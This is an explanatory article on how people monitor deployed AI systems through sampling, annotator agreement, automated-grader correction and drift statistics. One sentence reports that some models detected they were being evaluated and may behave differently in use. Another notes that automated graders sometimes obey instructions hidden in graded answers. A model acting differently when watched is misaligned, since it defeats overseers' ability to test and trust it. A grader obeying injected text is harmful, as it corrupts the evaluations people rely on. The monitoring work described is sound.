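# Human monitoring of deployed AI systems: scenario tests, edge cases, fairness checks and recalibration

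## What it means to monitor an AI system in use

Monitoring a deployed AI system means checking how it performs once real users or operations depend on it, and correcting it when it falls short. Voice assistants, recommendation engines, medical risk scores and chatbots all need monitoring. People read or listen to samples of the output, look into complaints, compare results between groups of users, and decide whether to repair or replace the model. Software does much of the rest, mainly counting and alerting.

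Engineers monitored servers for outages and slow responses long before modern AI, but those measurements miss much of what goes wrong with a model that learned its behavior from data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes silent failures, in which a system stays online and returns technically valid answers while the answers get worse. These failures produce no error message, so somebody has to check for them.

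### One fault, from first sign to repair

New shows, films and songs come out every week, and some become popular within days. An Amazon voice assistant had trouble with these titles because its speech recognizer, the model that turns audio into text, learned from older recordings in which they were rare or absent. When people asked for the TV show *Archive 81*, the recognizer sometimes wrote "arcade eighty one" or even "r. kelly one". In *Record Deduplication for Entity Distribution Modeling in ASR Transcripts*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2023) describe how their team dealt with such errors.

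The team started from live traffic, the transcripts that the recognizer produced. These are a distorted record of what people wanted, because the log contains misheard requests as the recognizer transcribed them. Users unintentionally did most of the judging. When a request brought up nothing useful, people often repeated it louder or more clearly and got a different transcript. If many users produced the same pair of transcripts, the team concluded that both meant the same title. The team also used clicks as evidence. If users chose the most popular result for a query more than half the times it appeared, the team took the query as a request for that title.

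A program then grouped the transcripts that seemed to refer to the same title, which revealed the popular titles that were often misheard. These errors came from a known weakness of recognizers that map sound directly to letters, which do badly on proper nouns and rare words. Retraining the model every week would have cost too much, so the team gave it a list of titles to treat as more probable when transcribing. The list can hold only a few thousand names, fewer than the number of songs released in a week, because a long list slows the assistant and can make it less accurate.

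In the check that followed, the chosen titles lowered the word error rate, a standard measure of transcription mistakes, by 0.67% relative to the old system across randomly selected requests, and by 13% on requests for the titles that the program had modeled. The seemingly obvious repair, raising the probability of the most frequently mentioned titles, made the error rate 2.78% worse. The check could count wrongly grouped titles as right because its reference transcripts came from the grouping program.

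The result of such a check depends heavily on which requests it includes. At Apple, Van Gysel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Phonetically-Augmented Discriminative Rescoring for Voice Search Error Correction*, worked on a similar fault, in which "play Pandorum", a request for a 2009 film, was transcribed as "play Pandora" and opened a music app. Their repair searches for titles that sound like the first transcript and compares them with the audio. On 41,000 randomly sampled requests that people had graded, the error rate stayed at 5.92%. On recordings of people asking for popular films by title alone, it fell from 5.80% to 5.37%. Searches for media made up only about 12% of traffic, so the random sample contained few requests that the repair could help. The random sample was still useful because it showed no harm to other requests.

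Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages. People first decide what to measure and what counts as normal (define). The system then records evidence (observe), compares it with the norm (detect) and reports the finding (notify). Someone works out the cause and severity (analyze), and a person or software changes the system (respond). Checking the change completes the cycle, which then repeats. In the sources they reviewed, software mostly handles detection and alerts, while people still choose the measures and investigate causes. There is little evidence on how well these approaches work. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live production.

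### NIST's definition and its six categories

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It defines post-deployment monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, made after a system enters at least partial working operation. The definition covers measurements of the system and the components that interact with it directly, but not broader ones such as how fast AI spreads through the economy.

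Others use "monitoring" more broadly. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) want governments to know which sectors use AI, how they use it, and how it affects employment or elections. Knowing this is different from knowing whether a system works correctly. A health ministry could learn that half its hospitals use a certain risk score without learning whether the score is accurate.

Rao and colleagues give three purposes for monitoring in the narrower sense: to confirm that a system works reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences of using it in new or changing settings. They also derived six categories from 87 papers and three workshops with practitioners.

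| Category | What people measure |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still does what it should |
| Operational | Whether the service stays steady across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of outputs |
| Security | Where attackers or misusers could exploit the system |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines |
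| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects downstream, such as effects on human flourishing |

The focus here is on functionality and human factors, and on compliance where the law requires monitoring. Server uptime, defense against attackers and effects on society at large are mostly out of scope. The boundaries between these categories are loose, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, they classify a workshop question about whether some groups suffer more adverse events under large-scale impacts, but comparing error rates between groups also tests whether the system works.

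### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers test systems before release, often at length, but a test contains only the inputs that its designers thought of. The simplest version of the Amazon team's grouping program matched 99.7% of misheard titles correctly on synthetic voices and made no wrong matches. On live traffic it found about 92%, and roughly 9% of its matches were wrong. Real recordings contained a wider range of errors. Part of the drop also occurred because the live system, to save time and money, supplied at most two candidate transcripts per request, while the test had used five.

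Outputs also differ from run to run. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran every task ten times per model. The models could call software tools such as a calendar. Their final replies matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons. The order in which they called the tools was much steadier, averaging 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. Steady order also mattered more than steady wording, as the models got 90% of runs right where the order was steady and 61% elsewhere. Someone who checks such a system should therefore look at what it did and not expect its wording to stay the same.

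An AI system can give different answers to the same prompt, and some of this variation is deliberate. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable word, yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports success rates that still varied over ten identical runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to the way servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer.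 Running a prompt once therefore shows a tester only one of the answers that users will get.

Stein and Dunlop note that a system's performance may change when someone connects it to a web browser or uses it in a new context. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in use. The conditions around a system also change over time, even if nobody modifies the system.

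### Three kinds of drift

Let x stand for an input, such as a patient's symptoms, and y for the outcome that the model should predict, such as whether the patient has flu. P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) how often each outcome occurs, and P(y|x) how probable an outcome is given a particular input. The whole pattern splits in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out:

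P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

The three kinds of drift differ in which part changes. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give medical examples of each:

- Covariate shift: the inputs P(x) change while P(y|x) stays the same. A hospital begins to see a different mix of patients.
- Label shift: the outcome rates P(y) change while P(x|y) stays the same. Flu becomes more common in winter, but a flu patient looks the same as before.
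- Concept drift: the relation P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. New medical guidelines mean that the same findings now lead to a different diagnosis.

Label shift can mislead people who monitor a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier recognizes 70% of flu patients and correctly clears 90% of everyone else. When 10% of patients have flu, its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 88%. When 40% have flu, accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 82%. An alarm on accuracy may then go off, even though the classifier is as good at spotting flu as before. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes this problem for several common drift detectors. The meaning of a positive result also changes, because the share of patients with a positive result who have flu rises from 44% to 82%. So label shift usually alters P(y|x) as well, and the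 three kinds of shift are less separate than their definitions suggest.

The trouble with *Archive 81* was mostly label shift. People pronounced the title as they always would have, but they asked for it far more often. Amazon's list of titles amounts to an updated P(y), so it could help without retraining.

A broken data feed can also look like drift. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that corrupted inputs change the observed distribution of inputs, P(x), but not the relation the model should learn. Retraining then fits the model to the corruption. Real drift can be harmless. If a hospital's new patients are ones the model already handles well, P(x) has changed but nobody is worse off. Statistical tests can detect a change, but a person still has to find out what changed and whether it matters.

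### Ground truth that arrives late or never

People need ground truth to know whether performance has fallen, but Dolin and colleagues describe it as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable after deployment. If a model predicts relapse within a year, people have to wait a year to score the prediction. A correct transcript exists only after somebody has listened to the recording. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. For a chatbot's advice, there may be no single right answer to compare with.

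Sadeghian and colleagues use τ for the time between a prediction and the arrival of its true outcome. At time t, measures that need outcomes can cover only predictions made up to t − τ, while checks on the inputs alone can run up to the present. With a delay of 30 days, an accuracy figure for the past 40 days covers only the oldest ten, so it would not reflect a fault that began last week. If traffic is steady, three quarters of the cases have no outcome yet. This delay probably helps explain why only two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed monitor concept drift, which can occur without any change in the inputs.

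Until real outcomes are known, people use substitutes such as repeated requests, clicks, or a shift in the model's predictions. These are available quickly, but each needs to be checked against real outcomes now and then.

### Calibration

Many systems give a probability instead of a yes or no, and people can check whether the probabilities match what happens. Suppose a model gives each of ten patients a 20% chance of flu. If two of them have it, the model is well calibrated on these cases. If five have it, the model's estimate was too low.

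Ten cases give little evidence of whether a model is calibrated. Even if every patient's true chance of flu is 20%, exactly two patients will have it in only 30% of groups of ten, and four or more will have it in about 12%. A calibrated model may also fail to distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. If five of ten patients are ill, a model that gives each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor decide which of them to treat.

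Drift worsens a system's calibration over time. In the earlier example, an estimated 44% chance of flu for every positive result would have been right in the first month but far too low in the second. Recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities to match recent outcomes, can correct this even if the model learns nothing new about symptoms.

### Who does the watching

Reviewers judge outputs against written guidelines. They transcribe recordings or mark replies as right or wrong, and their labels often serve as the ground truth for the rest of the monitoring. Experts do less routine work. They probe the system for failures that a random sample would seldom contain, and they trace faults to their causes. For example, it may take a radiologist to see that all the diagnoses reviewers marked as wrong came from the same scanner.

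In the scheme of Sadeghian and colleagues, operators can carry on, retrain the model, raise an alert while the current model keeps running, or return to an earlier version. An alert makes sense when drift seems likely but too few outcomes have arrived to retrain safely. The researchers tested an automated policy with all four options on 13 streams of data. When retraining took few resources, frequent retraining worked better. When it took more, the four-option policy beat all three simple alternatives on four of the streams, which suggests that caution helps mainly where a needless update would use a lot of resources.

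Users contribute signals, mostly without knowing it. Their corrections are plentiful and easy to collect but skewed. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and clicks depend on what the system displayed, which can create a feedback loop. Some of the people with the most at stake never use the system, such as job applicants whom a screening tool rejects, so they can't give feedback through it.

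Different companies often develop a model, host it and build applications on it, and each sees only part of what happens. Workshop participants asked who should do the monitoring and who must fix any problems found. Rao and colleagues list both as open questions.

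## How people review samples of live output

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies, as Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026). A reviewer summarizes what the user wanted, criticizes several versions of the reply and rates them from 1 to 7, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Software first removes names and addresses, but OpenAI acknowledges that some personal details get through. Google uses about 16,000 contract raters to score search results against a written manual, as Rijo describes in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026). Netflix has a panel of reviewers meet every week, and Airbnb collects labels during live work.

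Reading a system's output can help a team improve it, even if it doesn't show how often the system fails. To estimate a failure rate, the team chooses a sample with a known relation to the rest of the traffic, writes guidelines for what counts as a failure, and trains reviewers to apply them. Several people then label each item, someone settles their disagreements, and the team calculates the rate.

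### Random samples

In a simple random sample, every reply has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in all traffic. Complaints don't provide this estimate because they aren't a random sample. At Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, the share of views that went to rule-breaking content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

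Suppose reviewers find 3 failures in 300 random replies. The estimate is 1%, but another 300 replies might have contained one failure or six. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if the team repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of its intervals would contain the true rate. The usual textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), runs from −0.1% to 2.1% here, and a failure rate cannot be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

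[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers find three failures in a random sample of 300 replies, the 95% Wilson interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%. If they find six failures in the next week's 300 replies, the interval is 0.9% to 4.3%, which overlaps the first so much that the apparent doubling may be chance. Finding no failures in 300 replies doesn't rule out a true rate of 1%, because a sample that size would contain none about 5% of the time at that rate. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many labels, so measuring rare failures precisely by random review soon requires a lot of labeling.

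### Stratified and risk-weighted samples

A stratified sample divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. If the number of labels in each stratum is proportional to its size, reviewers can still use the plain average, and the sample can no longer fill up with easy requests by chance. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains that stratifying reduces variance because only differences within strata add to the error, not differences between them. Each stratum should therefore contain similar replies.

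A team may also give more labels to a stratum where it expects trouble. Suppose a system gives 100,000 replies a day and a program marks 5,000 of them as risky. Reviewers read 200 risky replies and find 20 failures, then read 100 of the others and find one. The raw share, 21 in 300, is 7%, which greatly exaggerates the problem because most of the sample came from the risky twentieth of the traffic. The team has to weight each stratum's failure rate by its share of all replies:

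0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%

Each risky reply in the sample represents 25 replies, and each ordinary one represents 950. This weighting makes the estimate unbiased, but one more or one fewer failure among the ordinary replies changes it a lot. If the reviewers had found no failures among those replies, the estimate would have been 0.5%, and with two it would have been 2.4%. The sample gave the team 21 failures to study, whereas 300 random replies would have contained four or five. The random sample would have given a more precise estimate of the overall rate, though, because most failures in this example occur outside the risky group.

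Risk weighting does better when the risk score picks out most of the failures. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest make an item's chance of selection rise with both its views and its risk score, then count each sampled item in inverse proportion to that chance. If item i had Cᵢ views and a chance pᵢ of selection on each draw, and Yᵢ is 1 when it breaks the rules and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of views that went to rule-breaking content is:

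Σ(CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/pᵢ)

Over a year of daily runs, adding the risk score made rule-breaking items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as they were when items were selected by views alone. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, so that the riskiest items left little room for the rest, made the interval 2.9 times wider than with the plain score. When the researchers made the score less accurate, the estimate stayed almost unbiased, but the interval widened by up to 63%.

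A poor risk score therefore wastes labels but does not distort the weighted rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the same holds when a team groups answers by the model's stated confidence, since the guarantee comes from random selection and weighting. A team can't correct afterwards for items that had no chance of selection, so Pinterest keeps even unscored content in the draw. Hand-picked items are also unsuitable for estimating rates across all traffic. *RealCompanion* (2026), a study of long-running conversations, selected 364 messages because answering them required memory of earlier exchanges. It used these for comparisons but calculated traffic rates only from a separate proportional sample, in which 3.4% of messages needed such memory.

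### Guidelines and training

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error and is calculated as if every label were correct. Whether a label is correct depends first on what the reviewers think they are judging. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen would apply too late. Someone has to decide what the answer should help the citizen do, because more careful reading won't settle the disagreement.

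What reviewers are asked to check limits what their scores mean. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, Project Lily's reviewers look for flattery, emojis and claims to human experience but flag only obvious factual mistakes. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of accuracy. One reviewer also complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. If guidelines change partway through a review, the effect on ratings can be mistaken for a change in the system.

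A trial run exposes many of these problems with little effort. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers had people label about 50 pilot items, answered their questions and revised the instructions before collecting five independent labels for each item. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking the draft against a list of common weaknesses before reviewers see it, since experts' time is expensive.

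Better instructions can make reviewers agree much more. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes three people learning to spot enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise unstated. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha rose from 0.018 to 0.454 as they refined the guidelines over three rounds, though practice may also have helped. The sharpest rise came after they specified what counted as controversial content.

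### Measuring and settling disagreement

The simplest measure of agreement, the percentage of items on which two reviewers give the same label, is nearly useless for rare failures. If each reviewer marked a random 1% of replies as failures, they would still agree on 98% of all replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts judged the explanations that an automated grader gave for its scores. They agreed in 66% of cases, but chance alone would have produced 61.24% agreement. So κ = (0.66 − 0.6124)/(1 − 0.6124), or about 0.12, which is barely better than chance.

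When kappa is low, Pinterest reviews its policy and training rather than starting by blaming individuals, because it takes a low score as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed (Tian, Paine and colleagues, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, 2026). The pattern of disagreement helps to tell an unclear guideline from careless work. When people labeled the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, they most often disagreed over whether a text was negative or neutral. This confusion stayed stable from batch to batch, and *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) attributes it to speakers' indirect way of criticizing. In later batches, disagreement rose across all pairs of labels, which suggested that people had started to label without paying close attention.

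Some reviewers are careless. In the enthymeme project, one person's labels were inconsistent throughout, especially toward the end of each set, and the researchers left that person out of the final round. But removing whoever disagrees most is a bad general rule, because that reviewer may be the only one who noticed the missing deadline.

When reviewers label the same item differently, a team can take a majority vote or ask an expert to decide. Tian and colleagues tested majority voting on a set of adult-content items, using experts' labels as the ground truth. The majority vote of three ordinary reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer's label, and the share of violations it caught was 4 points higher. That is a modest gain for three times the labor, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most reviewers make.

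*Beyond the Keyword* (2026) checked for such shared mistakes in 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety. The two original annotators disagreed on 489 posts, and review gave 80 of these a label that neither had chosen. The researchers then reviewed the 511 posts the annotators had agreed on and changed 120 labels, or 23.5%. Some of these changes may reflect a new reading of the categories rather than an error, but a team that reviewed only disagreements would have missed all 120.

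Agreement between reviewers, as measured by kappa, can also rise because they consult the same chatbot instead of judging the output themselves. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that OpenAI's contractors have lost work for using AI to produce ratings that were supposed to be human.

### Correcting an automated grader

People can't read 100,000 replies a day, so many teams let a language model do most of the grading. At Pinterest, people used to measure rule-breaking content monthly or quarterly, but a model now labels a sample every day. The model makes mistakes, and a team can estimate how many by having people label some of the same items.

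Two numbers describe a grader that looks for failures. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of good replies that it passes. If θ is the true failure rate, the grader flags a share p of all replies, made up of correct and false flags:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect screening tests:

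θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 2% of replies, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The corrected failure rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3%. Among 10,000 replies, there would be about 127 failures. The grader catches 101 of them and misses 26. It also wrongly flags 99 good replies, which brings the total to 200 flags.

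Although the specificity looks excellent, about half the flags are false because good replies are much more common than failures. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their grader mainly to avoid false flags. They estimate its error rates from people's labels on a random part of the same daily sample, and apply the correction once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

The formula is very sensitive to small errors in specificity. Suppose the 99% comes from 500 replies that people judged good, five of which the grader flagged. The Wilson interval for specificity runs from 97.7% to 99.6%, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2%. With fewer labels, the formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated how often language models recommended titles missing from a catalog. For films,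 the specificity estimate was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

It may then be better to ignore the grader and use the human labels on a random sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' replies, and none was accurate enough for the correction to do better, though one was on an easier benchmark. The condition is much harder to meet when failures are rare. By their formula, at a failure rate of 1%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above 99% to be worth using.

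With prediction-powered inference, the team instead starts with the grader's failure rate on all traffic and adds the average difference between human and automated labels (human minus automated) on a random sample. Suppose the grader flags 2% of all replies. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 22 (2.2%), while people find 14 failures (1.4%). The grader's rate is 0.8 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 2.0% − 0.8% = 1.2%.

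A refinement called PPI++ lets the team decide how far to trust the grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives it in this form:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all traffic − grader's rate on the sample)

In the example, the estimate is 1.4% + λ × (2.0% − 2.2%). By chance, the sample contained a slightly higher share of flagged replies than the traffic did, so the human figure is probably a little high. With λ = 1 the estimate is again 1.2%, and with λ = 0 it is the human rate of 1.4%. The team chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a grader whose flags are only weakly related to real failures gets almost no weight.

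The human labels must come from the traffic that the team wants to measure. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if failures were more or less common when people labeled the sample than they are now. The Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid after such a change, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. New kinds of failure may change both, so fresh human labels are safer for either method.

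A grader can also help without supplying any labels for the final estimate. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted items into ten bins by the grader's score, had people label a proportional share of each bin, and averaged the labels, weighted by bin size. Without the bins, the mean squared error on tasks about people's preferences was 7% to 62% higher. Adding the best possible linear correction based on the grader's scores reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. The binned design is a sensible start for many teams because it captures most of the benefit and grader errors can't bias the result.

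Moving human labels to bins where the grader showed low confidence was much riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the grader showed almost complete confidence on a bin in which people accepted only 77% of the answers, so the rule cut that bin from 25 human labels to five.

### How closely graders match experts

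Recent papers compare graders with people on very different kinds of work. *SecRespond* (2026) compares their scores for responses to computer break-ins, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) for proposed scientific laws, and *RECITE* (2026) for rewritten eligibility criteria. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) compares their scores for project management and conflict resolution skills shown in conversations, and *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) for a chatbot's answers to students about policies.

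| Source | What people and grader judged | Grader–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecRespond* | Steps in responding to a break-in | 0.94 | One expert only |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Validity of a proposed law | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| *RECITE* | Equivalence of criteria, scored 0–4 | 0.69 | 0.53–0.82 |
| *RECITE* | The same, scored yes or no | 0.29 | Not given |
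| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | Conversational skills | Similar to human–human | 0.45–0.64 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Whether retrieved text supports the answer | 0.40 | Not given |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Whether the answer is correct | 0.14 | Not given |

These figures are only roughly comparable, partly because several use weighted versions of kappa, which count near misses as partial agreement. Still, specific criteria seem to help. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading of legal answers, finds that a scoring guide written for the task is the most effective way to bring graders' scores closer to people's. The break-in study used detailed checkpoints and averaged the scores of three graders from different developers, and the average was slightly stricter than the expert's score.

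The policy chatbot's grader was more lenient than people on correctness, with an average score of 1.44 compared with their 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2. Their average scores for support from the retrieved text were almost the same. The grader was given that text, but judging correctness probably took knowledge that the text didn't contain. *SoK* lists other known faults: graders favor long answers, change their verdicts between runs, and sometimes follow instructions hidden in the answer they are grading.

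A grader that matches experts as well as they match each other is a reasonable substitute for one more expert, but where experts often disagree, that standard is easy to meet. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues at Google note that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30% to 40% or more. An overall agreement rate also doesn't show which kind of error a grader tends to make. On Pinterest's adult-content set, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) caught 22.5 percentage points more of the violations than a single ordinary reviewer, but with one prompt it also flagged 47.7 points more of the acceptable items. This might suit a team that wants to find as many violations as possible and has people check every flag, but the false flags would badly inflate a failure rate that isn't corrected for them.

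Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest letting several automated checks clear low-risk replies and send ambiguous or high-risk ones to clinicians. This saves clinicians' time, but if they see only the replies sent to them, they will never find the failures that the checks wrongly clear. Such failures can be common, as in the bin where a confident grader accepted answers that people often rejected. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of the cleared replies.

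## How changes in data and performance are detected

A team can estimate from a random sample that 2% of last week's replies failed. To learn whether the system is getting worse, the team has to compare such estimates over time and decide which differences are too large to be due to chance. It can make these comparisons only as often as people label new replies. Inputs arrive with every request and need no labels, so automated checks often start with them.

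### Comparing the inputs of two periods

The team chooses a reference window, such as the training data or a month in which the system worked well, and a current window, such as yesterday. It then computes a distance between the two and raises an alarm if the distance passes a threshold. The choice of reference affects which changes raise an alarm. A slow change may never look large compared with last week, even as it adds up relative to the training data. A shop that compares December with November will get an alarm every year, and comparing with the previous December avoids this.

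Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whose records they built a credit model. The team sorts inputs into groups. If group i made up a share pᵢ of the reference window and qᵢ of the current one, then:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ)

Suppose half of a voice assistant's requests came from phones and half from smart speakers, and the phones' share then rises to 70%:

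(0.5 − 0.7)(ln 0.5 − ln 0.7) + (0.5 − 0.3)(ln 0.5 − ln 0.3) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes a rule of thumb in which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change. The rule ignores sample size. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) points out that it therefore indicates a need for a new model too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large.

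A better threshold depends on how far PSI moves by chance. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, use the fact that if nothing has changed, PSI behaves roughly like a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom fewer than there are groups, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two windows. That gives these thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate:

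| Cases in each window | Threshold with 2 groups | Threshold with 10 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.077 | 0.338 |
| 400 | 0.019 | 0.085 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0034 |

With ten groups and 200 cases in each window, the population stability index (PSI) would pass 0.1 about 35% of the time even if nothing had changed. This figure comes from an approximation that was dependable in simulations from about 400 cases per window. PSI also can't be calculated when a group is empty in one window, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each window with the average of both, avoids this problem and gives fewer false alarms in small samples. But it also misses more changes. With 200 cases per window, it detected a simulated change 27% of the time, compared with 32% for PSI.

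Large samples create the opposite problem. With 10,000 cases per window, a change from 50/50 to 52/48 passes the threshold, although few teams would need to act on it. A team therefore needs to decide how large a change matters, as well as how sure it wants to be that the change is real.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids the arbitrary group boundaries that PSI needs for a quantity such as request length. For every possible length, it compares the share of requests in each window that are no longer than that length, then finds the largest gap, D, between the two shares. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold for D is about 1.36 √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of requests in the two windows. If 60% of requests used to have at most ten words and only 45% do now, and the gap is no larger at any other length, D is 0.15. With 200 requests in each window, the threshold is 0.136, so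 the test raises an alarm. With 100, the threshold is 0.19, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

### Comparing texts

The length of a request says little about its content. To compare content, a team can turn each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one number at a time, so a team has to compress the embeddings first, an approach that *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) examines. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works on whole embeddings:

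MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the current window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

If texts from the two windows are as similar to each other as texts from the same window, the result is zero. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each window but only 0.6 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4.

In *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023), Khaki, Aditya and colleagues at Amazon used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare a model's training texts with live ones. They shuffled both sets, divided them into small batches and computed the distance between batches. To estimate how large a distance could arise by chance, they pooled the two sets, drew random samples, split each sample in half and measured the distance between the halves. The method also identifies the live texts that differ most from the training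 texts, so people know which to read first.

The team tested this on a model that decides whether a sentence is about shopping, using about three years of data split by month. Months with more drift tended to have worse performance. The correlation between drift and AUC, the chance that the model scores a random shopping sentence above a random non-shopping one, was −0.65. This is encouraging, but drift rose over the three years while performance fell, and two series that both follow a trend will correlate even if neither affects the other. The correlation also leaves more than half of the variation in AUC unexplained.

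*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the result of such a test depends on the embedding. An embedding that captures topic but not tone can miss a sudden increase in angry customers. Khaki and colleagues compared four encoders on news articles and restaurant reviews. They found that all four detected the change, and that larger models and those built for whole sentences detected it sooner.

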